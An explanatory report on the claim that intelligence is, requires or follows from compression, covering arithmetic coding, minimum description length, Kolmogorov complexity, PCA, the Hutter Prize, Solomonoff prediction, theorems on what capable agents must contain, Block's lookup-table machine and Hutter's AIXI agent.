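# Compression, dimensionality reduction and general intelligence

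## What compression, dimensionality reduction and intelligence mean

Data compression re-encodes information in fewer bits. Dimensionality reduction replaces many measured variables with fewer that still keep some chosen property of the data. Engineers use compression to shrink files, and dimensionality reduction to make a table with hundreds of columns simple enough to plot. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) think the two are also a large part of what a mind does. In their view, understanding something means finding a short description of it, and a machine that found short enough descriptions of enough things would be intelligent.

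People hold this view in three versions of differing strength, and often shift between them. The identity claim is that intelligence is compression. *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, in which the computer scientist Matt Mahoney defends a contest he started in 2006, has a section headed "Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence". The sufficiency claim is that a good enough compressor will be intelligent, or very nearly so, whatever else intelligence may involve. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who funds a prize for compressing Wikipedia, writes in the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* that "Lossless compression implies AI". The necessity claim is that nothing can be intelligent without compressing what it observes.

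The identity claim entails the other two, but one can accept that compression is necessary for intelligence without accepting that it is sufficient. A proof that every successful agent must compress would support necessity but not sufficiency. A superb compressor that could not get anything done would refute sufficiency, and therefore identity, but not necessity.

### Short codes

A lossless compressor re-encodes data so that a decompressor can recover the original exactly. For example, it might replace a row of 279 red pixels with the instruction "279 red pixels". Zip and PNG are lossless formats. A lossy compressor permanently discards some of the data. Conklin's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* gives the example of a phone photograph that would fill about 25 megabytes as raw pixels but takes up about 3 as a JPEG. The discarded data includes fine variations of colour that the human eye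 barely registers. The MP3 format is likewise designed for human listeners, so it would probably lose the ultrasonic sound in a recording of a dog whistle. Lossy compression, unlike lossless compression, therefore requires a decision about what matters. Storing a table of corrections alongside a lossy compressor's output makes the compression lossless.

In lossless compression, if a model gives an item probability p, the ideal code for that item is −log2 p bits long, so likely items get short codes and unlikely ones get long codes. Doubling the probability of the item that actually turns up saves one bit (He, *tufazip*, 2026).

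Suppose a model reads a text one symbol at a time and, before each one, assigns a probability to every symbol that might come next. If the three symbols that come next had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, encoding them takes 1, 2 and 3 bits, or six in total. A second model that gave each of the three a probability of 1/8 needs nine bits. The second model may contain no information about the text, because a uniform guess over an eight-symbol alphabet also gives each symbol a probability of 1/8, and simply numbering the symbols takes three bits each. The first model saves three bits by predicting better. But probabilities must sum to one, so raising the probability of one symbol lowers the probability of others, which then take more bits if they occur. If the model had given the next symbol a probability of 1/1024, that symbol alone would have taken ten bits.

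Arithmetic coding produces files close to these ideal lengths. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities, and keeps the part belonging to the symbol that occurred. It then repeats the process on that part for each following symbol. After the three symbols above, the remaining interval is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64 wide, and a binary fraction of about six digits can identify it. The overhead is a bit or two for the whole message, however long, so predicting the symbols well is in this sense equivalent to compressing them well.

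The usual measure for text is bits per character (BPC), the model's average code length for one character. The two models above score 2 and 3, and lower is better. Researchers who work with files often use bits per byte instead, which is nearly the same for plain English. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) compressed a megabyte of English news from 2026 with gzip, a standard compression program, and with three Qwen3 language models released a year before the articles appeared. Gzip needed 3.03 bits per byte, the smallest Qwen3 model 0.80, and the largest one tested 0.60.

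That comparison favours the language models, because decompressing the file also requires the model. Greene recalculated the results with the models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a neural network) counted in the compressed size. The smallest model then needed 4,801 bits per byte and the largest 112,001, about fourteen thousand times the size of the uncompressed data. The weights stay the same size however much data is compressed, so they add fewer bits per byte on a larger dataset. Greene estimates that the smallest model would compress better than zstd, a stronger program than gzip, at around 2.9 gigabytes of news.

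A two-part code specifies a model and then uses it to encode the data. If L(M) is the length of the model M in bits, and P(X|M) is the probability that M gives to the data X, the total length is L(M) + log2(1/P(X|M)). The model can be so detailed that it contains a copy of the data, which leaves nothing for the second part to encode, or so trivial that the data must be encoded at full length. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the model with the smallest total. For twenty points scattered about a straight line, that will normally be the line, which takes two numbers plus some small deviations, rather than a contorted curve that passes through every point and takes twenty numbers to specify. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Vitányi and Li, 2008) describes this principle as a form of Occam's razor.

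The sender can also avoid sending the weights. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first stretch of text with the untrained network, both sides train on that stretch, and the sender encodes the next one with the slightly better network that results. The two copies stay identical throughout, so the only program that counts towards the compressed size is the training code, which is short. Memorising a stretch doesn't shorten its encoding, because the network has to predict the stretch before training on it.

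The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed universal computer, which is the limit of how briefly the object can be described. The first thousand digits of π look random, and ordinary compressors find no pattern in them, but a few lines of code can generate them, so their Kolmogorov complexity is low. Switching programming languages adds at most the length of a translator between them, which hardly matters for long objects.

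No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, and Mahoney gives a short proof. If a program could, another program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is at least n bits. Writing down the number n takes only a few digits, so for large n this second program is shorter than n bits. But by definition, no program that short can print a string of that complexity, which is a contradiction. Real compressors therefore give only upper limits on complexity, and failure to compress a string does not show that it lacks a pattern. Mahoney's example is a billion zero bytes encrypted with a known password. One sentence describes the file completely, yet nobody without the password could compress it unless they broke the cipher.

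### Few dimensions

The best-known method of dimensionality reduction is principal component analysis (PCA). Suppose a tailor measures the arm length and leg length of many customers. Each measurement has a variance of 5, in suitable units, and the two have a covariance of 4 because tall people tend to have long arms and long legs. On a graph, the customers form a cloud stretched along the diagonal. PCA finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, which here is the diagonal and roughly represents overall size. The variance along it is 9. The direction at right angles to it represents arm length relative to leg length and has a variance of 1. If the tailor records only the size score, he stores one number per customer instead of two and keeps 90% of the variance.

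PCA works the same way with more variables. It subtracts the averages, works out how every pair of variables varies together, and finds the direction of greatest variance. It then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to those already found, stopping after some chosen number k. (The directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the variances are its eigenvalues.) Of all projections onto k straight directions, this one gives the smallest squared error when rebuilding the original data from the k numbers. Because PCA uses only straight directions, it will report two or three dimensions for points along a coiled wire, even though each point needs only one number, its distance along the wire. The number of independent directions in which data really vary is their intrinsic dimension, and estimating it can take subtler tools.

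One reason to connect dimensionality reduction with intelligence is that discarding detail can help a system generalise, as in a method Mahoney describes for modelling word meanings. The method starts with a table of how often each word appears near each other word, then applies singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, and keeps only the few hundred largest components. If "star" often appears near "moon", and "moon" near "night", the reduced table will link "star" with "night", even if the two never occurred together in the text. Conklin makes the same case for lossy compression in general, arguing that a system without room to store every detail has to put similar things close together, which lets it generalise.

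Dimensionality reduction is usually a kind of lossy compression, so it also needs a criterion for what to keep. PCA's criterion is variance, which is not the same as importance. A tailor who wants to know whose arms are long relative to their legs will find the answer entirely in the 10% that PCA discarded. The units also matter, because recording arms in millimetres and legs in centimetres multiplies the arm variance by a hundred and tilts the main direction towards arms. The information bottleneck, a refinement, makes the criterion explicit. Someone has to choose a target, and the method discards whatever does not help to predict it.

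Having few dimensions is also different from needing few bits. In criticising statistical methods that penalise a model only for its number of parameters, Hutter observes that one real number with enough digits could hold a billion bytes of Wikipedia. That representation would be one-dimensional but would not compress the text. Conversely, a short random-number program can generate data that vary in thousands of directions. A result about dimensions becomes a result about description length only when the numbers have limited precision, and researchers in the two fields do not always account for this.

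### Intelligence as achieving goals

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, worked with Hutter in the 2000s on a definition of intelligence that would fit people, animals and machines. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and found three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it is related to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these features into an informal definition, in which an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

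*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the set-up with a game. A player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, a capable player notices after a while and changes their guess. The coins are the environment, the guesses are the agent's actions, and the money is a reward signal that defines the goal. Intelligence is then the ability to do well across a great many environments, most of them much harder than this one.

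Legg and Hutter write that they do not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside, as long as it performs well. They also do not consider knowledge enough for intelligence, and ask whether a library is intelligent because it contains a great deal of knowledge. On their account, the knowledge must be useful for some purpose.

This report uses "intelligence" in this sense because it leaves all three claims open. We can then investigate whether agents that achieve many goals must also compress, and whether good compressors achieve many goals. Defining intelligence as finding short descriptions would make the identity claim true by definition, but we still wouldn't know whether a system that finds them could run a laboratory or win a war.

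Not everyone defines intelligence by goals. The AI researcher François Chollet, for instance, defines it by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Legg and Hutter's mathematical version of the goal-based definition has some connection to compression, because it averages an agent's performance over environments and gives simpler environments more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor, which the informal goal-based definition does not depend on.

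Hutter writes that "Lossless compression implies AI", but on the same page he names compression and utility maximisation (choosing the actions with the best expected outcome) as two key concepts for a formal definition of intelligence. These statements are consistent only if choosing actions is comparatively easy once the compressor exists. Much of the dispute over whether compression is sufficient for intelligence is about how easy that step is.

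### Where the idea came from

The link between probability and code length goes back to Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948. Shannon later measured how predictable English is by having people guess the next character of a text. He estimated from their guesses that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character, for an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. In the early 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting any sequence by considering all the programs that could have produced it and giving the shorter ones more weight. This weighting is now known as the universal prior. Vitányi and Li credit him with the first formulation of prediction by shortest descriptions. Andrey Kolmogorov independently arrived at the same measure of complexity, and Jorma Rissanen, inspired by this line of work, formulated the MDL principle.

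In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahoney (1999) turned the theory into a proposal for testing machines. He argued that optimal text compression is harder than passing Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Filling the gap in "Roses are ___" takes the same knowledge of the world that a judge would probe by asking what roses are. In a fuller version of the argument, in his *Rationale*, Mahoney supposes a machine that knows the true probability of every string of human text. Given a question q, the machine can calculate the probability of any answer a by dividing the probability of q followed by a by the probability of q alone, and can then reply exactly as a person would.

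The argument is sound for a perfect model, and it covers only what typed conversation can reveal. Programs in 1999 were far from perfect. The best of the seven Mahoney tested needed 1.86 bits per character on *Alice in Wonderland*, well above Shannon's upper limit for human readers. He also scrambled a Thomas Hardy novel by swapping letters, words or phrases, and concluded from how much worse each program did that the better compressors made more use of grammar and meaning. Legg and Hutter were cautious about the test. They reported the criticism that a powerful compressor might not easily lead to a general-purpose AI, and pointed out that a young child knows a lot about handling the world that would be little help in compressing an encyclopedia.

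Hutter nonetheless put money behind the idea by launching the Hutter Prize in August 2006. It first used a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia, and since 2020 has used enwik9, the first billion bytes of one snapshot of the English edition. Entrants must reproduce the file exactly. Their score is the combined size of the compressed file and the decompressor, so moving the text into the decompressor doesn't help. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, an entry must run in under 50 hours with less than 10 gigabytes of memory. Each 1% improvement on the record earns €5,000, and smaller improvements don't count. Vladimir Ivanov's program fx2-cmix-T set the current record of 100,424,672 bytes, or about 0.80 bits per character, in July 2026. The starting point in 2019 was 116,673,681 bytes, and Ivanov's entry accounts for half of the progress since then.

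It is hard to tell whether 0.80 is really better than the roughly 1 bit that Mahoney estimates for human readers, because enwik9 is full of markup that compresses easily, Shannon's subjects worked with a reduced alphabet, and Mahoney wrote that nobody had measured how well people can predict this file. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, also questions whether a better score is a sign of more intelligence, since it must be possible to build a compressor that fits enwik9 closely and not much else. The winning programs do grow by adding to earlier ones. For example, *cmix-obias*, which held the record for five days before Ivanov's program, is a modified copy of the previous winner, itself assembled from older compressors, with a small pre-trained network added to correct its predictions.

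The rule against hidden text also has a drawback. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calls the contest elegant but says it has had almost no influence on mainstream AI, because counting the model's size shuts out the large models that drive progress. It calculates that a model one terabyte larger that saves 0.01 bits per byte would reduce the total size only if there were more than 800 terabytes of text. Neural networks can still compete by learning from the text as they compress it. The entry by He in Mahoney's benchmark, which uses the same file, includes only 4.33 megabytes of pre-trained weights, copies them into a much larger network, and trains that network during compression. The decompressor repeats every step. This entry compressed enwik9 to 105,388,353 bytes.

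The idea also applies outside the contest. Developers train language models to minimise the average of −log2 p, where p is the probability the model gives to the next piece of text. This trains the models as compressors, even if no one ever compresses a file with them. In 2023 two researchers then at OpenAI used this to explain why the models work so well. Jack Rae argued in a talk that training a language model amounts to lossless compression of its training text, and that the compressed size should include the short training program but not the enormous weights. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, argued that a good enough compressor of two bodies of data must exploit whatever they have in common, and that this is why learning from unlabelled text helps with other tasks.

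Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noted in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* that there was little empirical evidence to test these arguments that compression should produce ability, and set out to collect some. They measured intelligence as each model's average score on standard benchmarks. This is easier to measure than success at goals in a wide range of environments, but may not be the same thing.

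## The theoretical case that intelligence requires compression

The usual argument that intelligence requires compression is based on prediction. An agent that reaches many goals must in some way anticipate the results of its actions, and anything that predicts well can also compress well. Researchers have proved versions of both steps and have explained why a learner with limited data benefits from looking for short explanations. But "compression" has two meanings in this work, and a capable agent might need only one of them. Some results are about encoding data concisely with the help of a model, while others are about the model itself being short.

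### Turning a predictor into a compressor

Arithmetic coding can use any predictor, including one whose probabilities depend on everything that came before. Suppose a weather station has to send a record of wet and dry days, and the sender and receiver have the same simple model. The model gives the first day a probability of 1/2 of being dry, and gives each later day a probability of 3/4 of being like the day before. The sender encodes "dry, dry, wet" as follows:

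1. Split the interval from 0 to 1 in half, assign the lower half to "dry", and keep it. The interval is now 0 to 0.5.
2. After a dry day, "dry" has probability 3/4, so keep the lower three quarters. The interval is now 0 to 0.375.
3. The third day was wet, which had probability 1/4, so keep the top quarter. The interval is now 0.28125 to 0.375.
4. Find the shortest string of binary digits that stays inside this interval whatever digits might follow it. That string is 0101, which covers 0.3125 to 0.375.

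The receiver reverses the process. The number 0101 lies below 0.5, so the first day was dry. The receiver then runs the model on "dry" to get the next split, at 0.375. The number lies below that, so the second day was dry too. It lies above the third split, at 0.28125, so the third day was wet.

This message takes four bits, one more than a plain record with one bit per day, because the model assigned a low probability to the change of weather. Eight dry days in a row also take four bits, half the length of the plain record. They leave an interval from 0 to about 0.067, which four zeros encode.

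If the model gives the whole message probability p, the code is at most −log2 p + 2 bits long. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) point out in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, a survey of this field, that the sender needs only the model's next-symbol predictions at each point in the actual message, and never has to list the other possible messages. A bad model makes the code longer, but decoding is still exact provided both sides compute identical probabilities.

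A wrong model makes the code longer, by an amount that depends on how wrong the model is. The entropy of a data source is the lowest average code length that any code can achieve for it. If the weather really does repeat three times in four, its entropy is about 0.81 bits per day after the first. A model that gives wet and dry equal chances every day needs 1 bit per day, about 0.19 bits more. This excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. The average code length is therefore at most the entropy plus the divergence, plus 2 bits for the whole message.

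In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, to compress pieces of photographs and recordings of speech. It reduced the images to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%, compared with 58.5% for PNG, an image format, and 30.3% for FLAC, an audio format. Chinchilla's figures exclude the size of the model. For Llama 2, a smaller model, counting the weights raised the compressed size of a gigabyte of Wikipedia from 8.9% of the original to about 1,409%.

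Small models trained only on Wikipedia did not compress as wide a range of data. One with 3.2 million parameters compressed Wikipedia to 17% of its size but more than doubled the size of the images. It predicted pixels worse than uniform guessing would, and arithmetic coding turned those errors into extra bits. A low code length on one kind of data is therefore weak evidence of general ability.

### Turning a compressor into a predictor

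Code lengths also imply probabilities. If a compressor needs ℓ bits for a text, we can treat 2^−ℓ as the probability of that text. To predict the next character, Delétang and colleagues append each possible character to the text so far and compare how many bits each adds. If "a" adds 2 bits and "b" adds 3, their weights are 1/4 and 1/8, so "a" is twice as likely as "b". The method works with any compressor, and the researchers used it to generate data with gzip.

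The resulting predictions are not very good. Gzip is a weak compressor, but Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, also identify a problem with the method itself. Suppose a source produces 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. Compressed files contain whole numbers of bits, so the ratio between the two weights is always a power of two. The closest available ratio is two to one, which wastes about 0.014 bits per symbol, or about 14,000 bits over a million symbols. An arithmetic coder with the right probabilities would waste at most 2 bits over the whole million.

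Mazor and colleagues found a conversion that avoids this for compressors that preserve order, meaning that if one text comes before another alphabetically, its code also comes before the other's code. Arithmetic coding preserves order because it lays out its intervals alphabetically.

Converting a compressor into a predictor starts with feeding random bits to the decompressor. A text whose code is ℓ bits long comes out with probability at least 2^−ℓ, because that is the chance that the random bits begin with its code. All texts that begin with "the cat s" are adjacent in alphabetical order, so the random strings that decode to them are also adjacent. Two binary searches find the first and last of these strings, and the distance between them gives the probability that a text begins with "the cat s". Dividing this by the probability that a text begins with "the cat " gives the probability that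 "s" comes next.

Their theorem quantifies the equivalence between compression and next-token prediction, where a token is a word or piece of a word. A compressor is within δ bits of optimal if its average code length for a complete text exceeds the entropy by at most δ. An order-preserving compressor within δ bits of optimal yields a next-token predictor whose average loss is also within δ bits of optimal. Conversely, a predictor within δ bits of optimal yields an order-preserving compressor within δ + 2 bits. The extra 2 bits apply to the complete text, not to each token. Both conversions run efficiently (in polynomial time).

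The equivalence probably fails if the compressor does not preserve order. Whether it fails depends on whether one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and much of modern cryptography relies on them. Most researchers think they exist, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

The counterexample uses a pseudorandom generator, which exists if one-way functions do. The generator expands a random seed into a longer string that no efficient program can tell from random bits. Suppose a data source picks a random seed of 1,000 bits, expands it to 2,000 bits, and outputs the expanded string followed by the seed. A compressor can keep only the seed, since the decompressor can recompute the rest. It needs 1,000 bits, which is exactly the entropy, so it is a perfect compressor for this source. But a predictor reads from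 left to right, so it must predict the expanded string before it sees the seed, and to any efficient predictor those 2,000 bits look random. Mazor and colleagues prove that, for long enough seeds, every efficient predictor's loss exceeds the entropy by nearly as many bits as the seed contains.

If the source had put the seed first, prediction would have been easy, because everything after the seed can be calculated from it. Unlthe predictor, the compressor can look at the whole record before it writes anything. If one-way functions turned out not to exist, even in a slightly weaker sense, one could convert any efficient compressor into a predictor that is about as good.

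Language modelling is one kind of compression, and a compressor of another kind may be useless for prediction. This does not affect the claim that compression is necessary for intelligence, which only needs good predictors to be good compressors. The claim that compression is sufficient for intelligence can fail, however, because a good compressor may not be a good predictor. In practice this rarely matters for AI, because people who build a compressor out of a language model already have the predictor.

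### Why short hypotheses generalise

The argument so far doesn't require the model to be short. The Occam bound, a result from learning theory, gives a reason to prefer short models.

Suppose a learner receives examples with yes-or-no labels, such as emails marked as spam or not spam, and picks a rule that labels all of them correctly. The learner wants the rule to work on new emails too. Assume the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution, new cases will come from the same distribution, and the learner chooses from a list of at most 2^b rules fixed in advance. The list might contain every rule that fits in b bits.

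Call a rule bad if it would mislabel more than a fraction ε of new cases. A given bad rule labels one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it labels m independent examples correctly with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most 2^b bad rules on the list. The chance that any of them fits all the examples is therefore at most 2^b × e^(−εm). To keep this below some small δ, it is enough to have

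m ≥ (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. For a rule of 100 bits, an error rate of at most 5% and a 1% risk of being misled, b = 100, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. Then b ln 2 is 69.3 and ln(1/δ) is 4.6, so m must be at least 73.9/0.05, or 1,479 examples.

At this error rate, each extra bit in the rule requires about 14 more examples, while cutting the risk from 1% to 0.01% requires only 92 more. Memorising doesn't work, because a table of arbitrary labels takes at least one bit per example. Each example added to the table therefore raises the number required by about 14 or more.

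The proof depends on the number of rules on the list, not their simplicity. A list of 2^100 complicated rules would give the same guarantee as a list of 2^100 simple ones, as long as someone fixed it before seeing the data. Short rules are useful because there are few of them. The bound shows that short rules are enough, not that a learner needs them, and a long rule may generalise well for some other reason.

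A related result comes closer to showing that learning requires compression. Suppose an unknown rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides lies on a map, and a learner sees thousands of points labelled as inside or outside it. The learner can discard all but the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest of the points inside. The smallest rectangle containing those four points classifies every original point correctly. Goldberg and colleagues describe a theorem by Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff that generalizes this example. If a class of yes-or-no rules can be learned from a limited number of examples, whatever distribution they come from, then any sample can be reduced to a bounded number of examples, plus a few bits of extra information, from which all the labels can be recovered. The converse also holds, so learnability and compressibility are equivalent for this kind of task.

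This compression is measured in examples rather than bits, and a single example, such as a point on a map, may take many digits to write down. The theorem also sets no limit on computing time, so finding the compressed sample may be slow. Still, the theorem supports the idea that learning from limited data always involves discarding most of the data.

### The ideal predictor and its price

The Occam bound needs a list of hypotheses. Solomonoff's method lists every computable hypothesis, each of which is a probability distribution over sequences. The universal prior gives a hypothesis whose shortest program has length K a weight of 2^−K. The method predicts by taking a weighted average of all the hypotheses' forecasts, and hypotheses that forecast badly lose weight as data arrive.

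Suppose the data come from a computable source μ with complexity K(μ). The average includes μ with weight 2^−K(μ), so it gives every sequence at least 2^−K(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. Encoding a sequence with the average therefore takes at most K(μ) bits more than encoding it with μ itself. This limit does not depend on the length of the sequence, so the average error it allows per prediction, beyond that of μ, shrinks as the sequence gets longer.

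Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* bounds the total error in predicting a sequence. The error at each step is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities of each possible next symbol. The expected total over a sequence of any length is at most K(μ) ln 2, which is about 693 for a source μ whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long. If that source is deterministic, a method that always guesses the symbol with the highest predicted probability makes at most 1,000 mistakes in total.

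The bound assumes only that some program could generate the data or their probabilities. It is the best theoretical support for the idea that preferring short descriptions makes prediction possible. Hutter also built AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses actions, on the same foundation.

However, no program can carry out the method exactly. As with Kolmogorov complexity, a program can approximate the ideal probabilities ever more closely, but there is no general way to tell how close it is. Restricting the method to fast programs makes it computable but probably not practical. Goldberg and colleagues describe a version that would predict any efficiently generated sequence in polynomial time if there were an efficient way to estimate the length of the shortest fast program for a string. Such an estimator would also break the one-way functions on which cryptography depends. A short, fast program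 produces the output of a good pseudorandom generator, and the generator is secure only if nobody can find that program from the output.

### Why there is no simple master predictor

In 2006, Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no short, computable program comes close to Solomonoff's ideal. He considered programs that read the beginning of a sequence of bits and guess the next bit. Such a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it, no matter how much data and computing time it needs or how many errors it makes first. Even by this generous standard, a computable predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n.

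For any predictor p, the proof builds a sequence on which p is wrong at every bit. The first bit is the opposite of what p predicts from the empty sequence, and each later bit is the opposite of what p predicts from the bits before it.

The program for this sequence consists of p plus a few lines that run p and flip its output, so the sequence is more complex than p by at most a small constant c. Suppose that p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It does not learn this one, so this sequence's complexity must be above n, and the complexity of p must therefore be above n − c.

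Adding randomness to the predictor doesn't help. The opposing program can estimate which bit the predictor is less likely to guess and output that one, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss. The theorem also holds if the measure of complexity includes computing time, because flipping a bit takes almost no time.

Legg also showed that the limit is nearly tight by constructing a predictor only slightly more complex than n that learns all these sequences. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and follows one whose output matches the sequence so far. Some of those programs will never produce enough output, and no general method can identify them. The predictor therefore has a built-in count of the programs that keep producing output forever, which it uses to determine when to stop waiting. Its complexity comes from this count, which takes about n bits to write down.

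Solomonoff's method has a short definition and learns every computable sequence, but the theorem doesn't apply to it only because no program can carry it out. A simple predictor can learn some very complicated sequences, but not all sequences up to a high complexity. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 will eventually succeed on a sequence of a billion random bits followed by endless zeros.

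The theorem counts against the hope that intelligence itself has a short description, though not against the claim that intelligent systems compress their data. The code that trains a language model may be short, but by this theorem there are some patterns much more complex than itself that it cannot learn, however much data it gets. The sequences it fails on might never occur outside a proof, though. The proof constructs each one to make a particular predictor fail, and nothing suggests that the natural world produces data this way, so a short program might still learn everything that people care about.

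### What capable agents must contain

These results all concern systems that predict or classify. To prove that intelligence requires compression, one also has to show that an agent must be able to predict to achieve many goals. Jonathan Richens and his co-authors at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems of this kind.

In the first, from 2024, Richens and Tom Everitt considered an agent that makes a decision in an environment whose workings can change. A doctor, for example, might move to a hospital where a different disease is common or a test is less reliable. If the agent makes near-optimal decisions across a large enough range of such changes, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment. For an optimal agent, the reconstruction is exact. The theorem assumes that the agent has information about what has changed, that no single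 decision is best under every change, and that the decision does not affect the variables that determine how good the outcome is. The last assumption excludes most long-running activity, in which each action alters the situation for the next.

The second theorem, which Richens, Everitt and two colleagues proved in 2025, covers agents that act over many steps. It assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals made up of sequences of subgoals, and for every goal up to a certain length, it must succeed with a probability close to the best possible. Under these conditions, one can work out, from the agent's choices alone, the approximate probability that each action will lead from one state to another.

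The method offers the agent bets. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens 30% of the time. The robot must push it 100 times and can choose between two goals, having the door open at most 20 times or having it open more than 20 times. A competent robot will choose the second. If the threshold is 40, it will choose the first. Its choice switches at a threshold of about 30, which reveals the probability even if the robot cannot state it. Longer goals and more reliable agents give more accurate estimates. The method fails for agents that only care about the next step, and Richens and his colleagues show that such agents need not contain a model of this kind.

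Together with arithmetic coding, this result almost completes the argument that competence implies compression. An agent that is good at enough long goals contains a predictive model, and arithmetic coding can use that model's predictions to give short codes to what the agent observes.

But the predictive model need not be short. An environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions has ten million transition probabilities, and an agent could store them all in a table. If the environment's rules were random, no shorter description would exist, and a competent agent would have to be that complicated. If the rules were simple, the agent could still use the table, because the theorems concern only its behaviour. The agent does not even need a recognisable model inside it to satisfy them. A list of responses, one for every goal and situation, would be enough, because someone could still extract the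 probabilities by offering the agent the same bets.

Limited experience and limited memory, neither of which the theorems assume, push an agent towards a short model. An agent with little experience cannot learn ten million numbers separately, and an agent with little memory cannot store them.

### Intuition and lookup tables

The philosopher Jens Kipper argues in the journal *Synthese* that compression is necessary for intelligence. He starts with programs that play board games such as chess and Go. These programs have a search function, which looks ahead through possible moves, and a value function, which scores a position without looking ahead. The value function serves the same purpose as the intuition that lets a human player see at a glance that White is better.

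This leads to a paradox in which the less accurate of two methods seems more intelligent. A table could list every position with its correct score, and an ordinary value function does the same job less accurately. Yet people usually see intelligence in a strong player's intuition and not in looking up an answer. Chess already has such tables for positions with seven or fewer pieces, and few people would call them intelligent, although they are never wrong.

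Kipper's solution is that the value function, unlike the table, compresses. A player's intuition covers an enormous number of positions with limited resources, so it has to use what those positions have in common. He adds, as an empirical point, that any system with limited resources has to compress to solve complex problems, and that every actual thinking system has limited resources.

The standard counterexample to the claim that intelligence requires compression comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies. Its makers list every possible conversation up to some length and store a sensible reply for each. The machine then prints the reply stored for the conversation so far. From the outside it seems as intelligent as a person, even though it compresses nothing.

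The usual reply is that the machine could not exist. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, estimates its size for 100-word conversations with a 10,000-word vocabulary. There are 10,000^100, or 10^400, possible conversations, and the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Storing one entry on each atom would take 10^320 universes. Choi also argues that no finite table could hold the answer to every sum, because there are infinitely many. That argument is weaker against Block, whose machine only has to handle conversations of limited length, but the argument from size still applies.

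Whether the reply saves the necessity claim depends on whether the claim is about logical or physical necessity. Block's point was about the concept of intelligence, and a physically impossible machine can still be a counterexample to a definition. If intelligence is success at achieving goals, regardless of internal workings, then the table would be intelligent without compressing, so compression is not logically necessary. Kipper avoids this by making compression part of what "intelligence" means, but then the claim is partly a decision about language. The physical version is much harder to dispute. Any system that fits inside the universe and can hold an open-ended conversation must have a description far shorter than a list of its responses.

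That is still a weak requirement. A system could be a trillion times longer than the shortest program with the same abilities and still be far smaller than Block's table. The argument from size shows that some compression is necessary, but it gives no reason to think that, of two systems that both fit on a computer, the one that compresses better will be more intelligent.

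## The theoretical case that compression is not enough

A compressor supplies probabilities, but an agent must also choose its actions. Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, is a good test of how much more than prediction this requires, because it uses a version of Solomonoff's predictor. If an agent with such a predictor can still fail badly, it must lack something other than compression.

### A universal predictor that acts

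At each step, the AIXI agent chooses an action, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime.

Like Solomonoff's predictor, this one gives each hypothesis a weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of its shortest program. But its hypotheses take the agent's actions as input and produce observations and rewards, so it can assign a probability to each possible response to any action.

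The agent then searches through every possible future. Let h be the history so far, a an action, and e the response to it, which includes a reward r. If the predictor gives that response the probability ξ(e | h, a), the value of a history is

V(h) = max over a of Σ over e of ξ(e | h, a) × (r + V(hae))

where hae is the history extended by one step, and V is zero once the agent's lifetime ends. For each action, the agent averages the total reward over all possible responses, assuming that it will choose as well as it can at every later step. It then takes the action with the highest average. The rule is short, but following it takes an enormous amount of work. With ten actions and ten possible responses, each extra step multiplies the number of futures by 100, so looking ten steps ahead means evaluating 10^20 of them.

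AIXI is also harder to compute than its predictor. A program can approximate Solomonoff's probabilities ever more closely, but Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, proved that no program can approximate AIXI in this way. A program can, however, approximate an agent that does almost as well.

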